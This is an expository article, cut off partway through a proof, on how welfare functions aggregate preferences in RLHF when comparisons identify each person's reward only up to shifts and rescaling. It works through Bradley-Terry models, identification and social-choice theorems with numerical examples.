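# Aggregating preferences with welfare functions when individual rewards are only partly identified

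## Rewards, comparisons and welfare functions

A welfare function is a rule for making group decisions. For each option, it takes one number per member of the group, measuring how well that person does, and returns a single number for the group. The group then chooses the option with the highest number. Economists have compared public policies this way since the late 1700s, at first informally and then, in the twentieth century, with explicit mathematics. In the last few years, machine-learning researchers have applied the same rules to the problem of training one AI system on the judgements of people who disagree about what it should do.

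A welfare function needs numbers as inputs, and these are hard to obtain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes utilitarian welfare, the oldest version, as a sum of personal welfares that are both cardinal and interpersonally comparable. "Cardinal" means that the sizes of differences are meaningful, not just the order of the options. "Comparable" means that one unit for Ann is as much as one unit for Bob. Nobody observes quantities like these. An observer can record only that Ann chose one option over another, which gives much less information than a number would. How much can a welfare function still do when its inputs come from choices?

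### People, trajectories and policies

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions that people judge. It might be one attempt by a robot to stack a block or, for a language model, a prompt with its response or a full conversation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats each piece of text that the model adds as one action. Person i's reward for trajectory x is a number, r_i(x).

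A policy is a rule that produces trajectories, usually at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Person i's value for a policy, V_i, is the expected reward that person gets from it. If a policy produces a response worth 1 to Ann with probability 0.7 and one worth 0 otherwise, her value is 0.7. Preferences have to be aggregated because everyone in the group shares the same policy.

Training a language model on human feedback resembles an election, but *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points to some large differences. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. A language model has endless possible responses. Each evaluator sees only a handful, different evaluators see different ones, and developers want scores for responses nobody has seen. Developers therefore have to generalise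 from people's judgements to new outputs, as well as combine the judgements of different people. Dai and Fleisig found that research had focused almost entirely on generalising.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons because people struggle to put a number on a paragraph of text but can readily say which of two paragraphs is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers start from a pretrained model that has had some extra training on examples of good answers. They show annotators a prompt with two responses and record which one each annotator prefers. They then fit a reward to these records and adjust the model so that its responses score well under the fitted reward.

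Getting from recorded choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as the binary logit:

probability of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If the two rewards are equal, the person picks x half the time. If x's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. People therefore sometimes pick the option with the lower reward, and do so more often when the rewards are close. The function that turns a reward difference into a probability is called the link function. Here it is the logistic function, but other increasing curves with the same symmetry would also work.

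Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. With a single pair, and a person who chose x 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference is log(73/27), or about 1. A frequency has become a distance, though only on the strength of the assumed link function. With a real data set the developers train a neural network that can score any prompt and response, and they choose its parameters to minimise the sum, over all recorded choices, of

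log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

The last step usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rawat explains that the fitted reward only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty, training drives the policy towards degenerate outputs that the reward scores too highly.

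The final policy depends heavily on how strongly the reward is optimised. If the penalty has weight 1/β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(β r). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the better one gets 62% of their combined probability when β = 1 and more than 99% when β = 10. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that an aggregation error that looks minor in the fitted reward can become a large one in the final policy.

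The standard pipeline pools everybody's comparisons and fits a single reward function to them, as if all disagreement were noise around a shared opinion. When people really do disagree, this aggregates their preferences without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, propose labelling each comparison with the party it came from, where a party is a person or a stakeholder group with persistent preferences. They fit one reward per party and then choose one policy by maximising an explicit welfare function. This separates the statistical question of what each party wants from the normative question of how to weigh the parties against each other.

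### Four welfare functions

Zhong and colleagues work with three rules, each of which they apply to the values V_1, …, V_N of the N parties.

Utilitarian welfare is the mean of the values. A gain of 0.1 counts the same whoever gets it, so welfare can be high even when somebody does very badly.

Egalitarian welfare is the minimum. Only the worst-off person's value matters, and a gain to anyone else adds nothing, however large it is.

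Nash welfare is the geometric mean of individual values, or the N-th root of the product of N people's values. It makes sense only for nonnegative values. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's value exactly offsets halving another's. Nash welfare still favors a larger total, but one person's near-zero value pulls the whole product down.

A fourth rule comes from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Exponential welfare is

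(1/a) log( (1/N) Σ exp(a r_i) )

where a is a number that the designer sets. At a = 0 the rule is defined as the plain mean. As a falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as a rises towards plus infinity it approaches the maximum, so that only the best-off person counts. Negative settings are a way of moving gradually from utilitarian to egalitarian welfare.

These rules can rank the same options differently. Suppose one option gives two people rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.45 each. The unequal option has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.45), but the equal one has the higher minimum (0.45 against 0.1) and the higher Nash welfare (0.45 against 0.3). Under exponential welfare, the ranking depends on a. The unequal option scores slightly higher at a = −0.5 (0.46 against 0.45) but lower at a = −1 (0.42 against 0.45).

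The two approaches also differ in the order of operations. Zhong and colleagues first average each party's reward over everything the policy might produce, then combine the parties. Park and colleagues combine the people's rewards for each trajectory, then average over trajectories. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian mean, but it can for the other rules.

Data cannot settle which rule is right. Manski recalls that the economist Paul Samuelson, writing in 1947, left the choice of welfare function to society and saw the economist's job as working out the consequences. The equal weight that all four rules give to every person is also a choice that data cannot settle.

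### Two ways of not knowing a reward

Even after choosing a rule, the designer does not know the rewards that go into it. This can mean two quite different things.

One is estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the true difference in reward between x and y is 1, so that a person prefers x 73% of the time. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 after 100 independent comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000.

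The other is partial identification, where even unlimited data of the same kind would leave several answers possible. Econometricians have long distinguished the two, and Manski credits the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949, Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which we know the exact probability distribution that generates the observations, so there is no sampling noise, and he asked what would still be undetermined. The standard example is a survey with missing answers. Suppose 80% of people respond to a yes-or-no question and 60% of those say yes. If nothing is known about the rest, the share of yes in the whole population could be anything from 48% (if every non-respondent would say no) to 68% (if every one would say yes). Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow this interval, because the number of non-respondents would grow too. Better data would help, such as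 a way to reach the people who did not answer.

That interval is an identified set, which contains all the answers that fit the data-generating probabilities equally well. Molinari (2020) reviews three decades of methods for describing and estimating such sets in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the corresponding collection of rewards the "feasible set".

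Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify a person's rewards only up to an added constant. If Ann assigns a reward of 1 to x and 0 to y, she prefers x 73% of the time. If she assigns 11 and 10, she also prefers x 73% of the time, so we can't tell the two cases apart however many comparisons we collect.

Often this does no harm. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a source of data is good enough for a given purpose if all the rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to find the best policy for Ann alone, her data pass this test despite the missing constant, because adding 10 to all her rewards adds 10 to her value for every policy and leaves the best policy unchanged. This is presumably why developers who fit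 a single reward have had little reason to worry about the constant. With several people, whether the data pass depends on the welfare function.

In practice the two problems appear together as general uncertainty about the rewards, but they need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons makes estimates of reward differences more precise without providing any information about the constant. To deal with the constant, a team would have to ask a different kind of question, make an assumption, or find a decision rule for which the constant doesn't matter.

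### Two parties and three options

Zhong and colleagues open with a small example involving two parties of equal size and three options, A, B and C. Party 1 values the options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and Party 2 values them at 0, 1/2 and 1, so B is the obvious compromise.

If the comparisons are pooled without party labels, the data no longer single out B as the compromise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, party 1 prefers A to B 62% of the time and party 2 does so 38% of the time, which makes 50% overall. For A against C the figures are 73% and 27%, again 50% overall, and B against C also comes out even. A single reward fitted to these data has to give all three options the same score, so an arbitrary tie-break or a little sampling noise could select A or C and leave one party with nothing.

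With a separate reward for each party, the options look like this:

| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Exponential (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

Egalitarian welfare, Nash welfare and exponential welfare at a = −1 all rank B first. Under utilitarian welfare, all three options tie at 0.5, so the pooled data gave the right answer for a utilitarian and keeping the labels changes nothing. Separate rewards help in this example only if the welfare function depends on how the total is divided.

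B's win also depends on excluding lotteries. A policy that tosses a fair coin between A and C has an expected value of 1/2 for each party, as B does, so the two tie on egalitarian and Nash welfare as Zhong and colleagues define them. They avoid the tie by considering only deterministic policies in this part of their work. If rewards are instead combined trajectory by trajectory, as Park and colleagues do, the coin toss scores 0.38 at a = −1 and B wins outright. The difference between the two methods is substantive, because the coin toss gives the parties equal prospects but always leaves one of them with 0. It is also relevant to language models, which do produce their responses at random.

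The larger assumption is that both parties' rewards in the table are on the same scale, with the worst option at 0 and the best at 1. Without a shared zero and unit, it would not be meaningful to say who is worst off under A, or that the two parties do equally well under B. The comparisons did not supply that scale. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this for the zero point in their general model, where every party's reward includes the same positive constant. The constant cancels out of every comparison, but changing it can change which policy maximises welfare. Their guarantees hold for one fixed value, which they have to assume.

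## What one person's comparisons reveal about their reward

Suppose Ann will compare any pair of trajectories as often as an observer likes, so that the observer knows her exact choice probabilities. If she picks x over y with probability p, the Bradley-Terry model gives

r(x) − r(y) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

The right-hand side is called the log odds. The additive constant is still undetermined, so Ann's identified set includes every shifted copy of her true reward. How much more the set contains depends on which pairs she compares and what the observer assumes about her mistakes.

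Software still has to print definite numbers, so statisticians fix the constant by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual choices: making all the rewards sum to zero, or giving one chosen option a reward of 0. Either choice makes the answer unique without adding any information about Ann. A printed reward of 0 means "average" under the first convention and "as good as the reference option" under the second, not "no benefit".

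### Constants for prompts, and features that never vary

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Ann's reward from response y to prompt q is r(q, y). Adding a constant b(q) to her rewards for every response to q doesn't affect her comparisons, because the constant cancels. For example, if her rewards are 1 and 0 for two answers to a tax question, and 1 and 0 for two poems, she would make the same choices if her rewards for the poems were 101 and 100. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, she has 4,000 rewards. Unlimited comparisons within prompts give 3,000 independent differences between them, which leaves 1,000 constants undetermined, one for each prompt.

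Ann's comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each trajectory and a line between any two she compares. In general, her reward has one free constant for each separate piece of the graph, so it has only one if the lines connect all the dots.

A comparison between responses to different prompts would link two otherwise separate sets of responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt and argue that comparisons across prompts can train better reward models. But if Ann preferred a tax answer to a poem, her preference would be harder to interpret, because she might be judging how well each response does its job or how much she cares about the job.

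Real data sets are much sparser than the example of 1,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that reward modelling typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in only one. The graph is then a set of isolated pairs, and without further assumptions, nothing in the data relates one pair to another. Developers connect the pairs by assuming that reward is a function of features that responses share, usually a neural network applied to a numerical summary of the text.

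Much depends on this assumption, and even with it, comparisons can leave parts of a person's reward unidentified. Suppose Ann's reward is w₁ times accuracy plus w₂ times formality. If the two responses in every pair are equally formal, w₂ could be anything. If the more accurate response is always more formal by the same amount, only the sum w₁ + w₂ is identifiable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that comparisons identify only those directions of the parameters that change reward differences. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, notes the practical consequence that learned rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A network trained only on pairs of poems and pairs of tax answers will still give scores to both a poem and a tax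 answer, but the gap between those scores comes from the network's design and training procedure.

Connection is enough for identification, but it doesn't guarantee a finite estimate from finite data. If x wins all its recorded comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward diverges to infinity. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957, which says that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the options into two groups, each group contains an option that beat something in the other. An infinite estimate is an estimation error that more comparisons of the same pairs would fix, because every option eventually loses under the Bradley-Terry model.

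### The unit and the shape of the noise

People differ in how consistently they answer. A model can allow for this by multiplying the reward difference by a positive number k before applying the logistic function, so that a larger k means fewer mistakes. Ann then picks x 73% of the time whether the difference is 1 and k = 1 or the difference is 0.5 and k = 2. Her choice probabilities therefore determine only the product of k and the reward difference.

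The standard model sets k = 1, which measures Ann's rewards in units of her own noise. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves the corresponding result for several annotators who share one reward but differ in reliability. The data determine the reward r only up to a r + b, where a can be negative because the model allows for annotators who systematically answer backwards. Inferring even the direction of a preference therefore requires the mild assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than not.

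Comparisons reveal less about a person's reward when the model allows more flexible noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level and shows that comparisons then cannot jointly identify rewards and noise levels, but that judging responses against two fixed thresholds restores identification. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) lets the noise on different options be correlated and finds that infinitely many combinations of average reward and correlation produce the same pairwise probabilities.

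At the other extreme, Ann makes no mistakes. Her choices then reveal how she ranks the options but not how far apart they are, so if r fits, r³ and exp(r) do too. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than noiseless ones, since the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. Even with noiseless choices, the order is easier to learn than a utility function. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) give conditions under which any preference order that fits enough choices approaches the true one, but for utility functions they show only that a careful selection does.

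An unknown link function falls between these cases. Suppose Ann picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and that the same unknown increasing curve governs both choices. Then the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between B and C. If we set C at 0 and A at 1, B lies between 0 and 0.5. More options in between would narrow the range. Suppes and Winet, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, prove the limiting case, in which a well-behaved ordering of differences over a rich enough set of options determines utility up to its zero point and unit. So without a known link, comparisons reveal more than an ordering if one link applies to every pair, but little more than an ordering if the noise can change from pair to pair.

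In practice nobody has such a rich set of exact probabilities, and some researchers no longer try to recover the reward. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses comparisons only to estimate which of two trajectories is better. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) warns that a wrong link biases the inferred rewards, and learns a policy directly without identifying either the link or the reward.

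### Whole trajectories and single steps

In robotics and other sequential tasks, the reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps, often with later steps discounted. Comparing whole trajectories reveals differences between these totals but may not reveal how each total is divided among the steps.

Take a robot that stacks blocks, without discounting. Pay it 5 extra whenever it picks up a block and charge it 5 whenever it lets go. Every trajectory that starts and ends with an empty hand has the same total as before, so Ann's comparisons of these trajectories cannot detect the change. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

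R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from those at its two ends. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, where trajectories are infinite and γ is below 1, only −Φ(start) remains.

Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind. In the table, "noisy" means logistic noise of a known level, and a "fragment" is any finite stretch of a trajectory.

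| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with one common potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | All that noisy ones leave open, the unit, and possibly more |
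| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps and at least the unit; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | All that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave open, and the unit |
| Noisy demonstrations | Any shaping; any shift of reward among possible next states that preserves the average |
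| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

The potential shared by all starting states is the familiar additive constant. If every comparison stays within one starting state, each starting state can have its own potential. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so this gives the per-prompt constants again.

Comparisons of fragments leave no free constant in the reward because they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0 by definition. This fixes the zero point in theory, but a person asked to compare a paragraph with nothing might not use the same zero.

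Demonstrations reveal less about Ann's reward than comparisons do, because her behaviour shows what she does from a given state but not which state she would rather be in. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the classic proof to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that no amount of demonstration data can determine a potential that depends on the state.

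A developer can often find a good policy without knowing how the total reward divides among the steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give an algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. In their guarantee, a task with twice as many steps needs about 16 times as many trajectories for the same absolute error. This result depends on the objective being a sum over steps. If a trajectory counts only when every step succeeds, learning from one success-or-failure label per trajectory can take a number of trajectories that doubles with each extra step. The welfare functions introduced above take one number per person for a whole trajectory or policy, so they don't need rewards for individual steps.

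### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues find that most of this ambiguity does not affect which policy is best for Ann in the environment where she made her comparisons. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy, because the policy chooses only the response and not the prompt. The constant also cancels in the KL-penalised policy.

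The constant would not cancel if Ann had compared response A with B and C with D, all to the same prompt, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other. The unknown constant between the two pairs would then determine which response is best. For Ann alone, a free constant is harmless only if it is the same for every response the policy can choose between. The formality weight, which her comparisons never tested, also matters if the policy can vary formality.

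Not knowing the unit of Ann's rewards does almost no harm. Doubling all her rewards leaves her favourite response unchanged. It moves the penalised policy further from its starting point, but a developer can undo this by retuning β.

The distances between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Sun and colleagues argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough, since the purpose of a reward model is to pick out good responses. This holds for a system that generates several responses and keeps the best, but not for choices that involve chance. Suppose three outcomes have rewards 0, m and 1, and Ann can have either the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the other two. The gamble is worth 0.5, so she should take it if m = 0.3 and refuse it if m = 0.7, although the order of the outcomes is the same in both cases. Noiseless comparisons reveal only that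 order, so Skalse and colleagues name them as the exception to their favourable result. The penalised policy also depends on distances.

Ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can also matter in another. Comparisons don't determine the rewards of unreachable steps, and a new environment may make those steps possible. The ambiguity is worse when rewards are inferred from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that these rewards can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

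Ambiguity that is harmless for each person separately can change the collective choice once a welfare function combines their rewards. For example, adding 10 to all of Ann's rewards leaves her own comparisons unchanged, but it may make Bob count as the worst-off member of the group.

### Does the Bradley-Terry model measure intensity?

Someone might object that the comparisons reveal more than this suggests. The Bradley-Terry model estimates distances between options as well as their order, and those distances seem to be the intensities of preference that a welfare function needs.

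The distances depend on the assumed link, however. Suppose Ann picks x over y 73% of the time and z over w 99.9% of the time. The logistic link makes the second gap in reward 6.9 times the first. The normal curve, used in Thurstone's model of comparisons, makes it 5.0 times the first, and a Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails, makes it about 360 times. The links differ most for strong preferences, where mistakes are too rare to measure well.

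The objection can be taken further because the link is partly testable. If Ann prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the logistic link predicts that she prefers A to C 88% of the time, while the normal curve predicts 89%. Enough data could distinguish these predictions, but only if the noise has the same shape for every pair.

Even a correct link would not determine which numbers to average. Fang and colleagues write the same model in two ways. In one, each option has a utility u, and choices depend on differences in utility. In the other, each option has a strength exp(u), and the probability of choosing x is x's strength divided by the sum of the two options' strengths. Sun and colleagues use the word "utility" only for the strength. Both versions give identical choice probabilities, but they can rank lotteries differently. An even chance of u = 0 or u = 2 has an average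 utility of 1, which is worse than a sure 1.2. In strengths, the same lottery averages 4.2, which is better than the sure option's 3.3.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit, but only within a given format of representation. Bradley-Terry rewards are cardinal in this sense, relative to the logistic formula. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the possibility of basing cardinal utility on choices, so the reply to the objection is that intensities need support from something besides the model's fit, not that they are meaningless.

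In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) treat the utility gap between two options as random from one occasion to the next, and say that a person prefers the option the gap favours on average. With no restriction on the noise in this gap, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. If the noise is symmetric around its average, the person prefers the option she picks more often. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the order extends to options she has never compared directly, provided she has compared both with a third. Response times can replace some of these assumptions, as long as people decide faster when the gap is larger.

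Their example of asymmetric noise involves someone whose appetite for risk varies. This person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the average utility gap favours the lottery by about 0.05, because they prefer the lottery strongly when they do prefer it. This result depends on setting the utility of a payment of 1 equal to 1 on every occasion. Setting the utility of 20 equal to 1 instead changes the average gap to about −0.05, favouring the sure payment. Averaging one person's utilities across occasions therefore requires a common unit, much as averaging across different people does.

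### Inattentive answers and the cycle test

Noise that differs from pair to pair has an everyday cause, which is that some differences are harder to spot than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of each comparison as

default + attention × (difference in deliberative reward).

Deliberative reward is the reward an evaluator would assign after considering everything relevant. The evaluator's default covers habits such as favouring the first answer shown. An even split between two responses can mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that evaluators rarely notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

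Xing gives an exact test of whether any single reward fits a set of choice probabilities under the logistic link. The test adds up the log odds around closed loops of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. If a reward fits, each log odds is the difference between two options' rewards, so the sum around any loop is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every loop in a connected graph of comparisons, a reward fits and is unique up to an additive constant.

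In one of Xing's examples that fails the test, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators notice the difference between B and C easily and the other differences poorly, so A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is correct for each pair, but the log odds around the loop add up to 2, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward ranks B above A because B's lopsided win over C raises its score. More data of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

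Passing the test doesn't prove that the fitted reward is correct. A uniform taste for concise answers also passes, because it acts like a bonus attached to each response, and the fitted reward then includes that bonus. Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards, some set of defaults will reproduce the data exactly. Without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on each compared pair will fit, given suitable levels of attention. In the example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0.

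Xing ran the test on 15,001 decisive votes about 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single reward was true and only sampling noise produced loops (p = 0.008). A single reward therefore fits the votes closely but not exactly. Xing acknowledges that the votes come from many people and many prompts, and that pooling them can create loops by itself. The result therefore can't show that any one voter was inattentive or lacked a consistent reward.

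Testing one person would require them to compare the same few responses in closed loops (A with B, B with C, then C with A) many times. Ordinary training data contain no such loops because each response appears in only one comparison.

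## Which welfare functions depend on what comparisons leave open

A free constant in Ann's reward doesn't matter when the policy is chosen for Ann alone, but it may matter when the policy is chosen for a group. A reward profile lists one reward function for each person. Ann's comparisons narrow her reward to a set of possibilities, and Bob's do the same for his. Neither answered questions about the other, so any reward in her set can be paired with any reward in his. The group's identified set contains all the resulting profiles.

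A welfare function's ranking of option A above option B is meaningful only if it holds for every profile in the identified set. If A ranks higher under some of these profiles and B under others, something other than the data determined the ranking, perhaps a default in the software used to fit the rewards.

The economist Amartya Sen introduced this kind of test in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Sen specified when two profiles contain the same information and required the collective ranking to be the same for both. Which profiles count as containing the same information usually depends on what one takes welfare to be, but here it depends on what people were asked. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) points out that the approach has a preparation stage, in which an observer chooses comparable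 numbers for everyone. A developer who fits one reward per person and then applies a welfare function directly has skipped that stage.

### One example, five rules

Suppose option A gives Ann a reward of 4 and Bob a reward of 1, while option B gives Ann 2 and Bob 2.5. A has the larger sum (5 against 4.5) and therefore the larger mean. B has the larger minimum (2 against 1), the larger product (5 against 4) and the larger exponential welfare at a = −1 (2.22 against 1.64). So A is better under utilitarian welfare, and B is better under the other three rules. This disagreement is about values, and choosing a welfare function is supposed to settle it.

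Suppose we add 4 to all of Bob's rewards, so that A gives (4, 5) and B gives (2, 6.5). Bob still likes B better by 1.5 and still chooses it 82% of the time, so no comparison changes. A now has the larger minimum (4 against 2), the larger product (20 against 13) and the larger exponential welfare (4.38 against 2.68). All four rules now pick A. Nash welfare switches to A once the added constant passes 0.5, exponential welfare once it passes about 0.9, and egalitarian welfare once it passes 1.

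Adding the constant doesn't change the utilitarian ranking, because it raises the mean of both options by 2. In general, adding a separate constant c_i to each individual's reward shifts every option's mean by the average of the c_i, so the ranking stays the same.

Utilitarian welfare can instead change its ranking when one person's unit changes. If we triple Bob's original rewards, A gives (4, 3) and B gives (2, 7.5). B now has the higher sum (9.5 against 7), because tripling Bob's rewards is the same as counting him three times. Any factor above 4/3 would also put B ahead. The ranking by minimum switches to A (3 against 2), as does the ranking by exponential welfare. B still has the higher product (15 against 12), since tripling one person's rewards triples every option's product.

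Tripling Bob's rewards is easier to detect than adding a constant to them. If the noise level in his answers is known, tripling raises his probability of choosing B from 82% to 99%. The change is undetectable only if he might also be three times as noisy as the model assumed.

The table adds a fifth rule, Nash welfare measured from a baseline. This rule subtracts each person's reward under a fixed baseline option from their reward, then multiplies the gains across people. In the example, the baseline initially gives both people 0. For each "no", the table also gives the switch that the change causes.

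| Does the ranking stay the same? | Common shift (add 3 to both) | Separate shifts (add 4 to Bob's) | Common rescaling (divide both by 5) | Separate rescalings (triple Bob's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, A to B |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No, B to A | Yes | No, B to A |
| Exponential, a = −1 | Yes | No, B to A | No, B to A | No, B to A |
| Nash | No, B to A | No, B to A | Yes | Yes |
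| Nash from a baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rescaling all rewards by a common factor can change the ranking under exponential welfare, because the parameter a is measured in inverse units of reward. Dividing all rewards by 5 has the same effect on the ranking as changing a from −1 to −0.2, which brings the rule closer to the mean. A designer who knows about the rescaling can undo it by multiplying a by 5. But we can't tell how much a designer who chose a = −1 cares about inequality without knowing the scale of the rewards.

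Ordinary Nash welfare can change its ranking even when everyone's rewards shift by the same constant. Adding 3 to both people's rewards makes the products 28 for A and 27.5 for B. Zhong and colleagues therefore have to hold their constant fixed, even though they give every party the same one. Nash welfare also requires positive rewards. If software makes each person's rewards sum to zero, some will normally be negative. Two negative rewards have a positive product, so (−4, −4) would rank above (1, 1). List (2013), in *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, attaches the same condition to prioritarian rules, which add up powers of people's welfare so that gains to the worse off count for more.

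Nash welfare from a baseline passes every test because the baseline rewards shift with the other rewards. If all of Bob's rewards go up by 4, so does his reward from the baseline, and his gains stay the same. We can learn those gains from comparisons if they connect the baseline to the other options, but we can't learn from them which baseline to use. That choice can change the winner. If the baseline gave Bob −4 instead of 0, the gains would be (4, 5) for A and (2, 6.5) for B, and A would win.

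### What the classical theorems permit

How much of the table applies depends on the data. The kinds of comparison data described above closely match cases that welfare economists have studied since the 1970s.

| What comparisons reveal | What remains free | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of options | A separate increasing transformation for each person | Ordinal, non-comparable |
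| Reward differences, with a separate unknown noise level for each person | A separate shift and a separate rescaling for each person | Cardinal, non-comparable |
| Reward differences, with one unknown noise level for everyone | Separate shifts and a common rescaling | Cardinal, with comparable units |
| Reward differences, with known noise levels | Separate shifts | Slightly more than comparable units |

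The top two rows are bad news. Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem in social choice for the ordinal case, and Sen extended it in 1970 to the cardinal one. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must

- give a complete and consistent ranking for every possible profile,
- prefer A to B whenever everybody does,
- rank A against B using only the rewards from A and B, and
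- not simply follow one fixed person.

No rule does all of this. Knowing the distances between options doesn't help, because with two options there is only one distance per person, and rescaling each person's rewards separately can make that distance any positive size. Bob's rewards of 1 and 2.5 could as well be 0 and 1, or 10 and 1,000.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) suppose that rewards are inferred from watching how each person acts, which doesn't determine the shift or unit of those rewards. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total reward across people. Alamdari et al. conclude that methods unaffected by shift and unit are strongly preferable, and turn to voting rules. Their objection to adding up rewards is weaker for Bradley-Terry comparisons, at least if one accepts the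 model's unit.

A version of this problem arises in applied economics. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) discusses studies that infer consumers' utilities from their purchases and then average them to judge a price change. The average depends on which utility function represents each consumer's preferences, so purchase data can't identify the average without assumptions about how utilities compare across consumers.

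Under natural conditions, utilitarian welfare is the only rule that the bottom two rows of the table allow. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, adapted the proof from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. They keep the requirement that the ranking of two options depends only on the rewards from those two, and add that it doesn't matter who receives which reward and that an option wins if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's rewards are shifted by a separate amount and everyone's are rescaled by a common factor, the rule must rank options by the sum of rewards.

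The proof can be worked through on the example by adding a hypothetical option B* that gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, the same total as A.

1. Since names don't matter, A's rewards of (4, 1) are as good as (1, 4).
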